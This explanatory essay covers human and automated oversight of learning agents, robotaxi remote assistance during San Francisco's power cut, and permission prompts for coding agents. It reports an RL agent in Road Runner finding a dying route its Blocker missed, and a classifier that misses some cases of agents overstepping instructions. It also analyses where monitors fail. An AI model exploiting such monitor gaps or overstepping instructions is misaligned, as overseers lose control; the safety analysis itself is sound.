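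The likely reason in Pong is catastrophic forgetting, because an agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer receives the penalties that taught it to. Saunders and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game:

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning switched off |
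|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice alone can't explain the attempts at catastrophic actions, because the agent that always chose its most probable action made more of them while it was learning. The probability that a trained agent assigned to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 30%. Switching off learning would solve the problem in a fixed game, but an agent in a changing environment has to keep learning, so it needs a Blocker permanently.

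### How rare catastrophes drive up the cost

The overseer's working time, C, is the time per label multiplied by the number of decisions labelled. Saunders and colleagues split this number into two factors:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time the person needs for one decision, N_cat is the number of catastrophic proposals the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of decisions the person must watch for each such proposal. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

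The labelling took so little time only because an untrained agent often tries to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If labelling had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted work.

Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can fall off ledges. They estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee the training. At a tenth of a second per frame, which they treat as the fastest a person can work, the oversight would take about 350 eight-hour days.

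The same formula applies to the taxis. Suppose an overseer needs two seconds to judge each proposed crossing, and the Blocker again needs 120 dangerous examples. The operator also wants evidence that the Blocker misses at most one dangerous crossing in 1,000. If it catches all of n dangerous test examples, its true miss rate could still be about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so the test requires 3,000 further examples. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the labour is as follows:

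| Share of proposals that are dangerous | Time to collect 120 training examples | Time to collect 3,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 months | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 33 years | 833 years |

Labelling therefore takes longest for the agents that are already most careful. Saunders and colleagues suggest lowering ρ by using an agent that seeks out catastrophes while a person is there to block them.

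In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did something similar in simulation. They hid the penalty for collisions from the agent so that it would not quickly learn to avoid obstacles, and they started some runs right beside one. Each label took about 0.1 seconds because it only required judging whether the agent had hit the obstacle. Oversight took about three hours for tasks with a sliding puck and a robot arm, and five hours for tasks with a four-legged robot. A fleet operator could not start real taxis just short of a collision, so it would need a closed track or a good simulator.

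An agent that learns faster also leaves less for anyone to block. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, first let an agent learn a dynamics model and plan with it. They then used its successful runs to give a model-free agent a head start. A person blocked dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps before a Blocker took over. In both test environments, the agent had to cross a small grid to a goal, without stepping into fire in GridWorld or into water in Island Navigation. These are the total numbers of catastrophes during training:

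| Method | GridWorld | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

Prakash and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to better training data for the Blocker. They report that the Blocker missed fewer dangerous actions on average when trained on model-based data, but their figures don't support this. Averaged over four training set sizes, the Blocker caught 98% of dangerous actions with model-based data and 98.5% with model-free data. The model-based data did reduce needless blocks.

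In Island Navigation, the model-based Blocker with 1,000 labels caught every dangerous action in its test set, but the agent stepped into the water 22 times during training. A perfect score on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that a Blocker is safe.

### When the agent's behaviour moves away from the labels

A Blocker learns mostly from mistakes the agent makes early in training. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations and proposes actions that the overseer never labelled. The agent also receives a penalty for every dangerous action the Blocker stops, but may keep the reward for one that gets through, so training steers it towards any dangerous actions that earn reward and that the Blocker misses.

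This happened with an early version of the Road Runner Blocker. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to stop this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

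The researchers then checked the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a few labelling mistakes by the overseers had apparently caused many of the earlier deaths.

Saunders and colleagues propose bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling whenever the agent's behaviour changes. The operator has to notice the change in time, and in Road Runner the operator had little warning because there were few deaths for a long period. The Blocker's average accuracy on old data doesn't help either, because the agent may spend most of its time in the situations where the Blocker is wrong.

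### Disasters that begin before anyone can see them

All the catastrophes in the Atari experiments were locally avoidable, meaning the overseer could prevent them at the last moment. In Pong, the overseer didn't need to play well, only to recognise when the paddle was about to enter the forbidden zone. Lost points would be harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle, and the overseer would have to predict the course of the rally.

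Xu and colleagues studied this difference with two versions of a puck that must reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck can stop from full speed in one step in the first version, but needs 13 steps in the second because its brakes are weaker. A Blocker that checked only the current action prevented collisions in the first version but failed in the second, where it typically detected the danger too late.

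Before each action, their method, MBHI, also predicts the next steps under the current policy, using several learned dynamics models. An ensemble of Blockers then estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each predicted step. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and searches for a safer sequence of actions. MBHI nearly eliminated catastrophes with both pucks and reduced them in the robot tasks. The predicted sequence has to cover the time the agent needs to stop, but extending it further brought little benefit.

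The comparison was somewhat unfair to the original scheme. The labels marked only the obstacle as unsafe, so none of the simple Blocker's unsafe examples showed a puck that was still moving freely but could no longer stop in time. An experienced overseer might have blocked the puck 13 steps earlier, but would have had to predict its path, and the labels would have been only as accurate as that prediction.

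### When the overseer's knowledge is out of date

On ice, a taxi travelling at 30 km/h needs 13 metres more to stop, so the overseer has to intervene about 1.6 seconds earlier. An overseer who doesn't know about the ice will wait too long, even with normal reactions. People also predict the consequences of actions using a mental model, and a change in the environment can make it wrong, just as it can a learned model. A person has other information, such as a weather report or the sight of other cars skidding, but has to connect it to the taxi's next action.

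The Blocker has even less information. If its labels come only from dry days, it permits crossings that ice has made dangerous. Adding labels from icy days doesn't solve this if the sensors can't detect ice. Suppose an overseer permits a crossing on 900 dry days and blocks it on 100 icy days. The Blocker gets the same input each time and learns that the overseer blocks the crossing 10% of the time. If it blocks actions whose estimated probability of being blocked is above some threshold, then a threshold below 10% makes it block this crossing even on dry days, and a threshold above 10% makes it permit the crossing even on icy days.

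Even if the fleet can detect each change, somebody has to provide new labels. When one proposal in 100 is dangerous, collecting 120 new examples takes seven hours. At one in 10,000 it takes four months, so if the road changes every season, the next change comes before the new labels are complete. Until they are complete, a person would have to go back to checking every action. Saunders, Prakash, Xu and their colleagues kept the dynamics the same throughout their experiments, so none of them measured how much work this relabeling takes.

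The design of MBHI suggests a way to reduce the need for new labels. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a label such as "don't cross now" combines a judgement about what is harmful with a prediction of what the action will do. In MBHI, people label only the harmful outcome, and the dynamics models make the prediction. A collision is still harmful on ice, so those labels remain valid when the road freezes, and the fleet can update its dynamics models from ordinary stops. Until it does, the models will predict dry-road stopping distances, so the imagined taxi will stop safely even when a real one could crash. People will still need to provide new labels if they change their minds about what counts as harm.

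### How people intervene when they train robots

An ideal overseer would block every dangerous action and no others. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people supervise a learning robot. Eight participants watched a simulated robot learn three manipulation tasks, in 24 runs with about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task, which let them estimate the value of any state (roughly, the chance of completing the task from there) and of any action in that state.

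People tended to take over when the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall over several steps. They do not seem to have been reacting to single bad actions, because the robot's actions just before they took over were about as good as its other actions. The people's corrections were worse than the reference policy's actions and did not reliably improve the situation.

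The participants were helping a robot finish a task, so they may have waited longer than they would have if someone could have been hurt. But if overseers of a dangerous system also react to a trend, they will often block an action that came after the real mistake, and a Blocker that imitates them would learn to intervene late.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use the corrections as suggestions about what to explore. Their method gives the robot a bonus whenever a person intervenes, which encourages it to try actions similar to the corrections. If this is done in the obvious way, the expected bonus also makes the states just before an intervention look valuable, so the robot would learn to repeat the mistakes that made people step in. The method therefore keeps two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without, and uses the one without to estimate the value of everything that happens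 later. It achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

Other recent work also treats human corrections as imperfect. *OHP-RL* (2026) notes that the quality and coverage of corrections limit how well methods that imitate them can perform. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a badly matched takeover can make a robot's movements jump and its behaviour deteriorate afterwards. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned. The paper gives a procedure for when to step in and when to let the robot explore, but concedes that operators can't follow it strictly in practice. The same person supervised all the online training, so the experiments don't show how much operators differ.

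Some researchers now automate part of the intervention. *UniIntervene* (2026) presents a learned system that detects when a robot arm has stopped making progress and guides it back to a promising state. In five real manipulation tasks, it reduced human interventions by 57% compared with an established method, and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains such a system together with the robot's policy, so its timing can adapt as the robot improves. This addresses the shift that made the early Road Runner Blocker fail. A person can still override the robot.

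Both papers measure the share of steps in which a person controls the robot. The formula for human time counts every decision a person has to watch, including those in which they don't intervene. A 57% drop in interventions therefore doesn't mean a person can spend 57% less time watching.

### Letting the agent ask for help

To reduce the time a person spends watching, the agent has to detect when it needs oversight. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the overseer take a break while the agent is far from danger or in a region where the Blocker is reliable, and return when the agent approaches something new. For any new kind of catastrophe, they require the system to either block the action or make sure a person is watching.

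Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is possible. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x, such as the traffic at a junction, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at step t. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these values. Regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

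regret = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

The agent should bring this total close to zero while asking about an ever smaller share of its decisions. It never observes μ, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

The agent can learn from earlier answers only if they also apply to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, they assume that for all x and x′ and at every step

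|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. Using the mentor's answer from a similar situation therefore adds only a little risk.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe. The safe action varies independently between sections. With L = 1, the wrong action adds an average of 1 in 40,000 to the risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the others. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is around 0.001%, while the mentor's is 100%. Plaut and colleagues prove in general that if the agent asks about a share of its decisions that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches the maximum of 1.

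The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic. One version of the theorem also requires that the inputs not concentrate too heavily on a few values. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and updates the weights using the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. It follows a candidate's suggestion only if the mentor once gave the same answer in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

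With this algorithm, both the regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks its mentor a question approach zero as T grows. The agent ends up nearly as safe as its mentor, but if the mentor is reckless, the agent is no safer.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment where some actions can't be undone. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so an agent that gets stuck in a bad state keeps earning less reward than the mentor for the rest of the run. The agent's average loss per step still approaches zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help.

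The guarantee is very weak when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. If it takes n numbers, the bound on the share of decisions that need a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. For n = 10, and ignoring constants, the bound is 53% after a million decisions and falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴. The paper calls its bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and says that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

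Neither theorem covers an environment where the right answer changes over time. Both assume that the mentor's policy is fixed. The 2024 paper lets the risks vary from step to step, but an old answer must remain almost as good as the mentor's answer to a similar situation today. If ice covers the junction and x contains no information about it, the situation looks familiar and the agent doesn't ask. What follows depends on the mentor:

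- If the mentor can see the ice and would now answer differently, their policy is no longer a fixed function of x. The theorem doesn't apply, and the agent repeats advice that has become dangerous.
- If the mentor can't see it either and would give the old answer, the agent's regret can stay low, but only because both would make the same dangerous crossing.

A sensor for ice would help, because the first icy day would then look unfamiliar and the agent would ask. For changes that no sensor registers, the designers could include the date in x, so that past inputs gradually become less similar to current ones. The agent would then have to keep asking questions for as long as it operates. The bound on the number of questions grows with the distance between the most different inputs, and including the date makes this distance increase every day. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that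 questions become rare.

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) studies the simpler task of classifying examples when the correct labels change over time. Its algorithm works in batches and requires new labels in each one. The theory bounds the expected numbers of label requests and mistakes, but these bounds are useful only if some mistakes are tolerable.

Suppose the taxis meet 500 kinds of situation, and an overseer's answer for each stays valid for 30 days. If the environment never changed, the overseer would need to give only 500 answers in total. Because the answers expire, the fleet needs about 17 new ones a day for as long as it operates, and it still has no protection against an answer that suddenly becomes wrong.

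## Overseeing many deployed agents with few people

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. Waymo's first account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

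During training, the main burden of oversight was the time it takes to label rare dangerous actions. After deployment, a few people answer requests from thousands of agents. This takes little of anyone's time as long as the agents are unsure at different moments. The power cut made hundreds of cars unsure at once for the same reason, so the average number of requests was a poor guide to how many people the company needed.

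Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and somebody had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam.

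*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describes the same evening. The agency identified 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The power cut had therefore overloaded the staff who answer calls from the city as well as those who answer requests from the cars. SFMTA warns that its records can't neatly separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unreported.

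### How a backlog forms

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo doesn't publish how often the cars request help, so the request rates and answering times below are invented.

Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours and an answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet then sends 1,500 requests an hour, and 70 assistants can answer 8,400. On average, 12 or 13 assistants are busy. If the cars ask independently, that number usually varies by only three or four, so all 70 would practically never be busy at once. A manager who looked only at ordinary days might conclude that the company had far too many assistants.

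Now suppose the power fails in one city. The 2,200 cars elsewhere still each send a request every two hours, but the 800 cars in the area without power each send one every five minutes. Together they send 1,100 + 9,600 = 10,700 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 2,300 an hour. After an hour, a new request would wait about 16 minutes.

The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, however, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. Let W be the number of minutes from a request to its answer. A car in the dark area then asks once every 5 + W minutes and any other car once every 120 + W minutes. The assistants give 140 answers a minute, so the backlog stops growing when

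800/(5 + W) + 2,200/(120 + W) = 140

This gives a W of about 1.6 minutes. The delay is much longer if the questions are harder and each takes a minute to answer, which halves the right-hand side to 70:

| Situation | Work per answer | Time from request to answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 |
| Power cut | 30 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 220 |
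| Power cut with harder questions | 60 seconds | 10 minutes | 700 |

Doubling the work per answer makes the delay more than six times as long. Near the limit, reducing the work also shortens the delay disproportionately. If the cars in the dark area could drive for 6.6 minutes between questions instead of five, the 70 assistants would just keep up.

The calculation doesn't account for waiting cars blocking the cars behind them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that robotaxis were blocking one another and that clearing the jam might require freeing particular cars first. He also speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile network, the cars could not have received any help.

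### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can only give information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck must still be able to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Waymo gave a similar reply in its letter to the senator, explaining that the assistants don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. A car sends them a specific question, and its software can reject their answer. Answers take seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of questions before an answer arrives.

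This describes an ordinary day. At the dark traffic signals, cars that had asked for confirmation waited until an assistant dealt with the request, according to the company's filing. An assistant can therefore delay a car without ever touching the controls. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and he called the outage an "operational management failure".

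Waymo has since made two changes to address the backlog. An internal alert now reports sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the invented example, requests jump from 25 to 178 a minute, so an alert could come almost immediately, much sooner than with a test that detects a problem only after harm occurs. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they need to send fewer requests.

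Marking a region takes advantage of the correlation, because one person's judgement can replace thousands of separate confirmations. But a mistake in that judgement affects every car in the region. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports a later recall, in November 2026, that concerned manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes.

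In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. The office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are. The figure would also let outsiders judge whether there are enough assistants, which they can't do from the numbers of cars and staff alone.

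Waymo explains in its letter that it withheld the figure because it considers the raw number of requests immaterial to the cars' performance, since software updates have reduced requests per mile and the cars resolve most of their questions themselves. It plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. This is a fair objection to using the request rate as a measure of autonomy, but an average rate, even a falling one, doesn't show how many requests arrive when a whole district loses power.

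The Markey report also compares average signal delays between car and assistant, which range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. These delays matter a great deal if a person is steering remotely, but if the assistant only answers questions, the time a car waits in the queue can matter far more. Even the shorter wait in the power-cut example, 1.6 minutes, is about 300 times as long as a 300-millisecond delay.

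### Problems after the outage

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars or say when it would increase its capacity. The worldwide figures Waymo had published two weeks earlier imply about one assistant for every 43 cars. SFCTA also writes in its summary that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

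Robotaxis added to another traffic jam after the fireworks on 4 July. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a report that one disabled car held up a line of others, which waited behind it instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. The episode shows how one stationary car can immobilise several working ones, though there is no evidence that a backlog of requests was involved.

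Regulators have asked only limited questions about such disruptions. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate remote operations. In May 2026, state officials requested more information about rider safety during disruptions before deciding whether Waymo could expand its service. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the power cut. The commission's staff ruled the protest out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can drive safely.

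That department barred Waymo from all California freeways on 11 November 2026, after its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, and that it paused operations in two states in May because cars were driving into flooded streets.

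More assistants would probably not have prevented these incidents. A car requests help when its software detects something unusual. The software won't send a request if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one or, as with the taxi, can't detect ice. A short queue of requests can therefore mean either that the cars are handling conditions well or that they are missing a hazard.

### How well people judge what reaches them

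The queue calculation counts answers, whether or not they are right. People who supervise machines make several kinds of error that psychologists have measured.

Attention declines during long periods of watching. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Remote assistants work much longer than half an hour. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, and Tesla reports 7.5 hours of active work. But they mostly answer requests instead of watching for rare events, so Mackworth's result may overstate their decline. It applies better to an overseer who has to check every action a learning agent takes.

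People also need time to understand a situation before they can take control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. At 30 km/h, a car travels between 16 and 214 metres in that time. A remote assistant would also have to make sense of an unfamiliar street through a camera. These delays support the companies' decision to leave emergency braking to the car and use people only for questions that can wait. Unlike the other companies, Tesla lets its assistants drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles an hour.

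People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, which is known as automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with suggestions from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the suggestions in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all of them had been trained to use such systems. The experiment was small and used written cases, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a person who approves a taxi's next move.

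A machine can also rely too heavily on a person. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Two checks are much safer than one only if they fail independently. Suppose the car's software misses 1% of hazards and a person who checks the road themselves misses 10%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1%. But if the person accepts whatever the software proposes, together they miss 1%, the same as the software alone, though the operator still pays for both checks.

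### Software agents that ask for permission

The same problem now affects agents that write programs and run commands. By default, many of them ask a person before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. The company says that repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

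A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. The operator can tell this person from a careful reviewer only by including test requests that should be refused. This takes many tests, because a reviewer who refuses all of 30 test requests could still be missing about 10% of the dangerous ones, by the 3/n rule used earlier for the Blocker.

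The number of agents makes individual approval harder still. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent asked one question an hour and a person could answer it in 30 seconds, answering them all would take 250 people working without a break. Software agents, like cars, can also become unsure at the same time, since thousands of them may depend on the same program library or website. If a service they all use failed and each agent asked a question every five minutes, answering would take 3,000 people.

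Questions about finished work take longer to answer than questions about a single command. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a paper from July 2026, states the problem in its title. Suppose an agent writes 3,000 lines of code an hour and a careful reviewer can read 300. Reviewing all of that code as it is written takes ten people. A single reviewer would have to read ten times too fast, skip nine lines in ten, or leave the agent idle for most of the day.

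Software agents can usually wait for a human's answer more safely than cars can, because a stopped car may block an ambulance. Engineers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with no access to important files or outside networks. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. Nobody has to predict what each command inside the sandbox will do, as long as the boundary holds and nothing valuable is inside it. But to reach a live database or send a message to a customer, the agent has to leave the sandbox, and a person or an automated system must again judge the consequences.

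### Where to spend limited attention

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its staff can check 5,000 a day. For simplicity, assume that the staff recognise every dangerous action they check and can stop it in time.

If the staff choose at random which 5,000 actions to review, they stop about five of the 100 dangerous ones. This is poor protection, but it doesn't depend on anybody's prediction of which actions are risky. It also lets the staff estimate how many actions are dangerous. If that number rises tenfold, they will find about 50 in a day, whatever the cause.

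Most companies prefer to let the agent, or a separate model, send the riskiest cases to a person. If the risk scores are good, the 5,000 actions with the highest scores might include 90 of the dangerous ones, so people would prevent 18 times as much harm with the same effort. But this works only if the scores predict consequences correctly. After a change that the model can't detect, dangerous actions may look routine and get low scores. The staff could then find fewer dangerous actions than they would by checking at random, perhaps none, and might mistake the drop for an improvement.

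The company can guard against this by splitting the checks. Suppose staff check the 4,000 actions with the highest risk scores each day, which still include 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, and 1,000 chosen at random from the rest. The random checks normally find a dangerous action about once every ten days. If something changes and all 100 dangerous actions get low scores, the random checks find about one a day, so within a week or so the staff have good reason to distrust the scores. This has two drawbacks. Staff check slightly fewer high-risk actions, and after such a change nearly all the dangerous actions still get through for several days.

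Automated reviewers can examine every action. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. At these rates, it would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, few enough for the staff to check them all. But the 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

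Like the risk score, an automated reviewer has to predict consequences, and it may be wrong in the same cases as the agent. If both are built on the same language model, they may share a blind spot, as the networks that had all learned from dry roads did. A reviewer with different training data, or with information the agent lacks, would be a more independent check, but it could still miss a new danger.

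The company could instead slow the agents down until people can keep up. In the power-cut example, the cars elsewhere need 1,100 answers an hour, which leaves 7,300 for the dark area. That is enough for about 608 cars at 12 requests an hour each, so the company would have to withdraw 192 of the 800. It can calculate this from the length of the queue and the rate of requests, without knowing what any particular car will do next.

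Slowing down still requires a safe way to stop. A program can usually pause where it is, but a car has to leave the traffic lane. It may have to cross several more dark junctions to reach a parking space, and each crossing can produce another request. In San Francisco, the largest number of reports reached the city between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The company had begun to call cars back at about 3 pm, but only because its own facilities had lost power. If an operator waits until the queue is long before withdrawing cars, any requests those cars make on the way to parking join that queue.

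The order in which people answer matters too. If one car is blocking nine others, answering it first frees ten cars instead of the one freed by answering a car on a quiet side street. Choosing the order requires predicting what each delay will cause, but only over the next few minutes, and someone who can see a map of the stopped cars can check the prediction. In the case of the delayed ambulance, city staff had already told Waymo by phone at 5:28 pm which car was in the way, but they had to call again at 5:55 pm to ask when help would arrive.

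SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and companies to rehearse them with the city, on the road if necessary. A rehearsal with a few dozen cars and the traffic signals switched off would show how often each car requests help and how long an answer takes. The queue calculation had to use invented values for both. The rehearsal would not show how the cars behave in a flood or an earthquake unless it included those conditions too.
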